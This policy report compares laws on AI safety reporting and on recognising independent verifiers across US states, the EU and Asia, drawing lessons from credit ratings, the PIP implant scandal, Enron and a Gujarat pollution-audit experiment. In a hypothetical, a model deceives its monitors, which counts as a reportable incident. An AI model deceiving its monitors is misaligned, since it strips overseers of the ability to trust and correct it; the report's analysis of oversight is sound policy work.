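Law firms differ on when these duties begin. The National Law Review's table gives January 1, 2028 for incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protection. Latham & Watkins and Skadden write that the act takes effect in 2027 and that certain obligations follow in 2028, but they don't give a year for every duty. The last section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles this by putting the whole act into force on January 1, 2027, so a duty starts that day unless its own clause gives a later date, which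 only two clauses do.

| Duty in Illinois | Date in its own clause | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Transparency report with each new model | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Ban on false statements; whistleblower protection | None | January 1, 2027 |
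| Safety framework | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2028 |
| Outside audit | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first counts as a large developer, if later | The later of the two dates |

A developer that relied on the National Law Review's dates could therefore miss a full year of incident reporting.

The staggered start creates one uncertainty. All three states require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment could argue that it has nothing to summarise. That argument is weak in California and New York, because the safety framework has to describe how the company assesses this risk, and breaking the framework is a violation. Illinois won't require a framework until 2028, so a company could try the argument there during 2027, although most large developers will already have a framework for California.

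The Illinois emergency agency will also receive less from the audits than some summaries suggest. Under the act, the developer sends the agency and the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report, not the full report described in the National Law Review. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still make redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes, but the act gives them no clear right to it.

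Suppose Quillon's engineers discover at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model has deceived its monitors in a way that meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Quillon must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to California by March 16. If the incident also puts someone's life at imminent risk, Quillon has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, which in all three states may be the police or another public safety agency. The official who reads AI incident reports might therefore hear about the most urgent cases later than the police do, so a receiving authority would be wise to arrange in advance for other agencies to pass such warnings on.

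### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives more documents and has stronger powers than any of the American bodies. The EU's AI Act places its safety duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, so the office knows which companies have to report.

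The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets out the details. Signatories give the office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety. Meta has not, and must show by other adequate means that it complies. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies in Meta's position may face more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the office will know less about how they meet their obligations.

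Signatories also report serious incidents, and the deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then a final report within 60 days explaining the root cause and what the company has done about it. New York and Illinois let a developer amend its first report but don't require follow-up. Their officials may never learn why an incident happened unless they ask or write a rule.

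The EU also defines incidents more broadly. Suppose that Quillon has signed the Code and someone copies the weights of its model without hurting anyone. Quillon must tell the AI Office within five days. The three American states require a report only if the theft results in death or injury, even though a warning would be most useful before the thief has used the model.

Unlike the American recipients, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act does not require the office to verify each report. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how often it will use them.

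Each member state had to name national authorities by August 2, 2025 to supervise AI systems in uses such as hiring and credit, and many missed the date. This doesn't affect reports on frontier models, which go to the AI Office. But once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a company whose hiring software causes serious harm will have to report it to the authority of the country where the harm occurred. If that country still hasn't named an authority, nobody there will be able to take the report.

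### Filing in Asia

China has had compulsory filing the longest. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, companies that offer the public an algorithm or a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the 2022 rules, the company must file within ten working days of starting the service, and the regulator must register a complete filing or explain a refusal within 30 working days. In practice, regulators have required generative AI services to be registered before they launch publicly.

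China's system is stricter in one respect than anything in the United States or the EU, because officials review the filing and can withhold registration. But they look mainly for illegal or politically sensitive content. The generative AI rules don't cover models that never reach the public, so Quillon's internal version would be exempt. The system shows that a government can handle compulsory filings for many AI services, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can check claims about catastrophic risk.

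South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the American laws. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and demand documents when it suspects a violation, but the act doesn't require it to verify every submission. The ministry also promotes the national AI industry, so it may be reluctant to scrutinize developers closely.

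Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require anyone to file reports and sets no penalties. The government can study harmful cases and issue guidance, and companies are expected to cooperate. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 1, 2026, requires providers to classify their own systems by risk and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any that are medium or high risk. Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an outside assessment body. Because the classification depends largely on how people use a system, the ministry may learn a lot about a medical chatbot but little about whether the developer of the underlying model kept its safety promises.

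### Where nobody has to receive a report

The US federal government does not require frontier developers to file safety reports. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the order let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. Federal officials may see a model before its release, but no law requires the developer to tell them whether it has followed its own framework. Britain has no law requiring frontier developers to file reports either, and India's 2025 governance guidelines are voluntary.

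In the table below, "verifies" means having to check whether a report is true. Reading it or being allowed to investigate is not enough.

| Jurisdiction | Who receives | Who verifies | Who publishes | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody | The developer; the office gives a yearly account of incidents | Attorney general |
| New York, from 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody | The developer; the office publishes a list of filers and a yearly report | Attorney general; the office for disclosure statements |
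| Illinois, from 2027 | Emergency agency; attorney general for incidents and audits | Nobody until 2028, then an outside auditor | The developer; the agency publishes a list of filers | Attorney general; the agency for disclosure statements |
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | Nobody for every report; the AI Office may investigate | The developer, in summary where necessary | European Commission |
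| EU states without a named authority | Nobody at national level | Nobody at national level | Nobody at national level | Nobody at national level |
| US federal level | Nobody by law | Nobody | Nobody by law | Nobody |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | The regulator, mainly for content | The regulator lists registered services | The regulator and other ministries |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Nobody for every report; the ministry may investigate | Nobody by law | Ministry of Science and ICT |
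| Japan | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody by law | Nobody |
| Vietnam | Ministry of Science and Technology | Outside bodies, for some high-risk systems | Nobody has to publish the full file | State authorities |
| United Kingdom | Nobody by law | Nobody | Nobody by law | Nobody |
| India | Nobody by law | Nobody | Nobody by law | Nobody |

A developer has legal duties in every market where it offers its models, so Quillon can't escape New York's filing rules by moving its headquarters to London. The more serious gap is that the British government has no right to see what Quillon files in New York. New York's officials may choose to share incident reports and summaries with other governmental bodies. A government without its own filing system could ask New York for a sharing agreement long before it passed a law, though it would depend on New York's willingness to share.

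Congress could also change who receives the reports. New York's office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but the developer must then send the office a copy of each report when it files with the federal authorities. Illinois's emergency agency is to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits, and a developer that follows them counts as complying with the state act to that extent. The Illinois clause doesn't require developers to send the state a copy, so the agency could stop receiving incident reports from those that follow the federal rules.

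## Recognising the organisations that verify

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to choose and hire an outside auditor, but the state has no procedure for deciding who is fit to be one. Quillon could hire Larkfield, an invented firm of twelve engineers who have tested models for years and would ask for the raw test logs, or it could look for a consultancy that has never examined a model and promises a signed report within two weeks. The attorney general might not be able to tell which report deserved more trust, and an insurer or a hospital would find it even harder. An authority that recognises verifiers makes this judgement in advance for everyone who later relies on their reports.

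### The steps of recognition

Accreditation bodies have assessed laboratories, inspectors and certifiers for decades, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17011 lays down how they should work. Their procedure is the most complete model for anyone who has to recognise AI verifiers:

1. The accreditor adopts criteria for each kind of work. There are separate standards for testing laboratories and for bodies that certify products. Since 2025 another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has covered bodies that certify a company's system for managing AI.
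2. The applicant names the tasks it wants accreditation for and hands over its procedures and staff records.
3. Assessors find out whether the applicant can do the work. They interview its staff and watch them on a real job. Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows.
4. Someone who took no part in the assessment makes the decision, which covers only the tasks the applicant has shown it can do.
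5. The accreditor keeps checking, and reassesses the body fully at least every five years.
6. If the work deteriorates, the accreditor can suspend the accreditation, narrow it or withdraw it.

The third step costs the most and is the most informative, since Larkfield's engineers could have excellent degrees and still overlook a skipped test. Accreditation covers only specific tasks, so accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 shows only that a body can judge whether a company manages AI in an orderly way.

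### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, the first American law to set up a procedure for recognising organisations that verify AI safety, on September 9, 2026. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the Government Operations Agency in charge. Some summaries still describe a new state commission, which legislators removed before passing the bill.

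The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), along with the application requirements and a procedure for suspending IVOs. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods, whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Because the agency is only required to consider these points, it could designate an applicant that is weak on one of them.

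Larkfield would apply by describing its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and by supplying documents that let the agency verify these claims. The act does not require officials to observe Larkfield at work or test it, although they could add either to the application requirements. The act also sets no deadline for deciding an application and no date by which the first IVO must exist.

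Larkfield would report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report would summarise its methods and describe any changes to its application, governance or funding that affect its independence. It wouldn't have to include anything about the developers Larkfield had examined, so legislators might not learn from these reports whether Larkfield had ever found a breach.

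The suspension procedure must take account of six kinds of failure, according to the text in GovBuddy:

- departures from appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

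A verifier that repeatedly missed serious breaches would presumably fall under the fifth. But someone would have to notice, and the act doesn't require the agency to compare an IVO's conclusions with what was later discovered.

The act does not oblige developers such as Quillon to hire an IVO, which probably explains why the final version met so little resistance. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0, having passed an earlier version by 31 to 7. Designation is still useful to third parties, because a hospital could require in its contract that a California-designated IVO check Quillon every year, and a later law could refer to the list of designated IVOs. The designations will come too late for the first Illinois audits, because the Illinois duty begins on the day the California criteria are due.

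### The register of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the same agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California law requires Quillon's safety framework, so an audit of the controls behind it would almost certainly count.

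To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, and pays an annual fee. The agency publishes the information with a notice that the state doesn't endorse any auditor. The law forbids unregistered people to do the work but doesn't test those who register.

Once registered, an auditor must staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills, may not audit systems it helped to build, and must keep its evidence for at least ten years. Each report must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not stop its employees from doing so. The agency can then investigate, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving it notice and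 a chance to fix the problem.

The two California laws strengthen each other because an IVO that performs covered audits will also have to register under AB 1405. From 2029, the agency can therefore use complaints and investigations under that law to decide whether the IVO should keep its designation under SB 813.

### Audits without recognition

California took the opposite route to Illinois, for reasons given in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of the bill. Earlier versions of four California bills, on subjects including frontier models, companion chatbots and health care, would have required independent audits, but none had become law with that requirement. Three other bills that would require audits were still pending. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no settled standards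 for audits or auditors. The committee concluded that legislators were interested in audits but lacked a framework for deciding who could perform them.

Illinois's act, SB 315, does not license auditors. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", few of which yet exist for frontier AI, and relies on disclosure to make up for this. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, describe their conflicts of interest, and set out their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general can therefore judge the quality of an audit afterwards, but has no licence to revoke if the audit is poor.

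This may work well enough while the law covers only a handful of developers. An official with five audit reports to read each year could get to know every auditor, and might learn more that way than from a certificate. But other readers see only the redacted copies and would have to trust the attorney general to speak up about a bad auditor, which the act doesn't require.

Other states have done less. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits from the RAISE Act before it became law, and Virginia chose to study whether a verification scheme is feasible. TechNet, a trade association, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that Ohio had a bill on IVOs and Connecticut had a pilot programme, and warned that developers could face several incompatible sets of best practices.

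### The federal bill

Congress is considering a licensing system for IVOs that developers would have to use. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and would require every large frontier developer to retain one. The following month Obernolte introduced a revised plan, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Congress has not yet passed.

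The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two verification duties. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. Quillon would meet this revenue threshold if it earned $2 billion in each of the three years, but it would need an IVO only if it had also spent at least $10 billion on AI.

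The IVO would go beyond auditing compliance and judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough. This would help with companies that meet their commitments only because they commit to little. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back an unwelcome finding. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO would have seven more days to state whether the response is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

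A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. Applicants would submit a plan with their methods, staff qualifications and procedure for prescribing corrective action, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. The grounds for revocation are stricter than California's. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete, or one that had verified models with unacceptable risks, unless the IVO had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer hadn't carried out.

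The weak point is the word "acceptable", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkfield, as an IVO, concluded that a model had a one in 10,000 chance of killing 50,000 people, or five expected deaths. Larkfield's engineers have no special authority to decide whether faster drug research is worth that risk. Two IVOs could agree on every fact and reach opposite verdicts, and the Under Secretary would have little basis for calling either one incompetent.

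According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting in this field, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois acts. The Illinois audit would be at risk. SB 813 would probably survive because it doesn't require developers to do anything.

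### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU has the most developed system, but it doesn't apply to frontier models as such. A certifier that wants to become a notified body under the AI Act applies to its country's notifying authority, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body. Each member state has only one accreditation body, and these bodies don't compete but do review one another's work. The notifying authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it has relied on other evidence. Authorities can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts.

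Notified bodies assess only certain biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside certificate. Companies that sell high-risk software for hiring or credit generally assess it themselves. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and no notified body is responsible for checking whether their developers comply. The Code of Practice calls for independent external evaluators in many cases, but the developer finds them and no authority designates them.

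| Design | Who recognises verifiers | What a verifier must show first | Must developers use one? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, methods, independence | No | Law; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration only | Information about itself | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits | Law; register due by January 1, 2029 |
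| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody | Nothing to any authority | Yes, large developers | Law; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody | Competence, which the developer judges | Yes, large developers | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Under Secretary of Commerce | Adequate plan, qualified staff, independence from the AI industry | Yes, very large developers | Bill |
| EU notified bodies | National authorities, usually after accreditation | Competence, independence, insurance | For some high-risk systems, not for general-purpose models | Law |

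### What recognition can confer

Official status can give a verifier access to a developer's records. The federal bill would entitle IVOs to see staff, systems and unredacted materials on request. SB 813 includes no such right, so Larkfield would see only what its contract with Quillon allowed. Illinois grants access to any auditor the developer hires, so a legislature can provide access without recognising verifiers. But recognition makes access easier to justify, because a verifier that leaked Quillon's secrets could lose its recognition.

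A verifier's conclusion can also have legal effect. A notified body's certificate may decide whether a medical device goes on sale. In California the effect is slight. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause mentions only the standard, not IVOs, so an audit by an undesignated firm that followed the same standard would seem to count equally. Either side could cite an audit, Quillon if it was clean and a victim if it found the skipped test.

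The bill originally offered developers far more protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses the first version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that evidence could rebut, but the final act does not include that presumption either.

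Legislators had good reason to remove this incentive. A developer with near-immunity has little reason to keep looking for dangers once it has its certificate. The Consumer Attorneys of California also told the committee that courts could already take compliance with good standards into account. But without the protection, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit. The remaining benefits are a better reputation and some help in court, which may not be enough for a company that expects the audit to go badly.

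The federal bill would give the protection to the verifiers. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for some protection, since a firm of twelve people can't insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But the immunity would also cover gross carelessness. The EU instead asks notified bodies to carry liability insurance, and capping damages at the insured amount would keep small verifiers in business while still giving them a financial reason to be careful.

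Recognition can also make results comparable if every verifier has to meet the same minimum requirements. The federal bill would set these by regulation. California lets each applicant propose its own methods, so two IVOs might examine Quillon quite differently, though their annual reports would at least show the difference. Even under common rules, a reader would need an assurance level to know how thorough a particular check was.

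### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-known warning against officially recognising verifiers comes from the history of credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. To exclude worthless ratings, it counted only those from "nationally recognized" agencies, at first Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Regulators of banks, insurers and money market funds later adopted the same category. Many investors then needed a recognised agency's rating before they could buy a bond, whatever they thought of the agency's judgement. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were by then selling "regulatory licences", the legal permissions that came with a rating, more than information.

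The SEC published no formal criteria for recognition and admitted few newcomers. The economist Lawrence White counted four in the first 25 years, but mergers had left only the original three by the end of 2000. When banks began to sell complicated mortgage securities, the same three agencies rated most of them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year. Congress required a proper registration procedure in 2006, too late to affect most of these ratings. In 2010 it told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules.

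Recognition was only one cause of the failure. Issuers also chose and paid the agencies, and the agencies' models badly underestimated how many homeowners could default at once. But recognition protected the agencies from losing business over bad work, because customers who had lost confidence in them still had to buy their ratings. The FRONTIER Act would create the same captive demand among the largest AI developers. SB 813 would not, because developers with a low opinion of the IVOs could choose not to use them. Some captive demand would still arise if hospitals or insurers made an IVO's approval a condition of business.

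Defenders of the federal bill can reply that its drafters avoided two of the SEC's mistakes. The criteria would be public, and the licence would depend on whether the verifier's judgements proved accurate. The second condition is harder to apply in AI than in finance. Thousands of bonds mature or default every year, so a rater's errors eventually show up in the default rates. AI catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might keep its licence for a decade because none had occurred.

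Regulators could avoid this problem by using the laboratories' proficiency test. Officials would prepare the records of an imaginary developer, plant ten breaches in them and ask each applicant to find as many as it could. With a pass mark of five, the verifier in the earlier example that catches 70% of breaches would pass about 95% of the time, and the one that catches 10% would pass about once in 600 attempts. Real breaches may be harder to find than planted ones, and applicants would try harder in a test than on a routine job. Even so, the agency would learn far more from the result than from a list of qualifications. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act requires such a test, but officials could add one under either.

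### The PIP breast implants

A verifier can meet every formal requirement and still miss a fraud that a surprise visit might have exposed. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved file. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and inspected it regularly. It announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the paperwork beforehand. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

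In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to do everything necessary to find out. A French appeal court nevertheless held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Much of the trouble lay in the task that legislators had set. They had asked a competent body to check whether PIP had a sound system on paper, and patients took the certificate to mean that the implants were safe.

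The same misunderstanding could arise with AI. An IVO might confirm that Quillon has a good framework and a test team, and a hospital might conclude that someone had checked the model its patients depend on. The EU responded to the scandal by tightening the supervision of notified bodies and requiring unannounced audits of device makers at least once every five years. SB 813 leaves inspection methods to the applicants and the agency. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the EU's approach because it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding.

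### Too few verifiers and unsettled standards

Stricter rules can leave too few organisations to do the verifying. Far fewer notified bodies qualified under the EU's new medical device law than had worked under the old one. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to obtain new certificates, partly because the remaining bodies couldn't handle all the applications.

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to qualify as AI verifiers under the bill's first version. A coalition of consumer and children's groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Fathom might be the only one. The federal bill would require the largest AI companies to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), starting a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. The delay is sensible,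 because companies can't hire an IVO until one is available. But if only one had a licence by then, they would all have to hire it at whatever price it set. The bill would at least make Congress aware of this problem, because it requires a yearly report on competition among IVOs and on their independence.

Fees can shut out small firms as well. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records an estimate by the Government Operations Agency that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford that, but Larkfield might have to give up an engineer. Accounting firms have another advantage, because CalMatters' text of AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting the independence and competence rules if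 they follow their own profession's standards. It also sends complaints about them to the state accountancy board. The profession has long experience of audits, but its general standards weren't written for judging whether a model can deceive its monitors. The agency could reduce the cost to small specialists by basing fees on revenue and letting them qualify for one kind of work at a time.

The objection that standards are premature came mostly from industry. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the seven-member commission in the June 2026 version of SB 813 couldn't match the expertise of established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final act requires the agency to draw on existing standards and to revise its criteria as the technology changes. In 2024 Anthropic thought it was too early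 to know which standards AI systems should meet and favoured trial runs, but by June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and suggested exploring licences for evaluators.

If authorities waited for settled standards before recognising verifiers, developers would release several more generations of models in the meantime. But an authority that recognises verifiers now will misjudge some of them, and will struggle to defend a suspension if nobody can say which "appropriate standards" the verifier broke. Short designations would limit the damage, because an IVO would have to requalify under newer criteria and the agency could decline to renew it without proving misconduct. In the first version of SB 813, every designation expired after three years, but the act that Newsom signed sets no expiry date.

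## Keeping verifiers independent of the companies they check

A licence or designation may show that a verifier is competent, but the verifier can still have reasons to be lenient with a developer. Suppose Larkfield's engineers examine Quillon and find the skipped test in the logs. Whether they report it plainly may depend on what they expect to happen to Larkfield afterwards.

### How a company gets leverage over its verifier

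Quillon chose Larkfield but could have chosen a firm that asks fewer questions, so verifiers who want work have a reason to become known for leniency. Quillon also decides whether to hire Larkfield again. Suppose it pays $2 million a year whatever the report says, but Larkfield thinks an adverse finding would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%. The finding would then cost Larkfield $1 million in expected revenue next year, a substantial loss for a firm of twelve engineers.

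Nonprofits that take no money from developers can face similar pressure, because they need access to the developers' models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and largely set the terms, so an assessor who hopes to see the next model may avoid findings that would annoy the company. Buck, of Redwood Research, says his organisation is less exposed to this pressure because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers.

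He also describes an assessor's options when a developer refuses access. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by refusing. If it assumes the worst, as Milgrom's sceptical regulator would, the developer can tell its staff that the assessor is uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, at first rated Google's security poorly because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

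Finally, Quillon may hire the people who examine it. A Larkfield engineer who hopes to work at Quillon next year has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Engineers who used to work at Quillon may still own shares in it, which are hard to sell quickly if the company is private. These interests could lead even honest Larkfield engineers to persuade themselves that six more weeks of training changed very little.

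### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The energy company Enron had most of these kinds of leverage over its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Its chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's internal standards group, kept objecting to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

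American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit under government supervision that registers auditors of public companies, inspects them and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of each firm's audits and review the working papers. The act also banned many kinds of consulting for audit clients, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the lead partner to leave the account after five years. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

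Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux could only partly rule out other differences between the two groups of countries. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

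Even with this improvement, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. Inspectors can lose their independence too. From 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, and some KPMG partners had the files reworked in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this.

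Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw accreditation. Its inspectors could open Larkfield's files on Quillon and see whether the engineers had found the skipped test and left it out of the report, or had never asked for the logs. California's register will help, because auditors will have to keep their evidence for ten years. With these inspections, a lenient verifier would risk losing its accreditation, although a company could still drop a verifier for being strict.

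### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, took away companies' power to choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

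Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution control board and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
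- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

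Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported dust within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, but 59% of the colleges' dust readings were above it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
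| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80%, though the dust readings show that some auditors still slightly misreported their figures. Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the result.

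About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it by nearly half. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

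The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from the board, which threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

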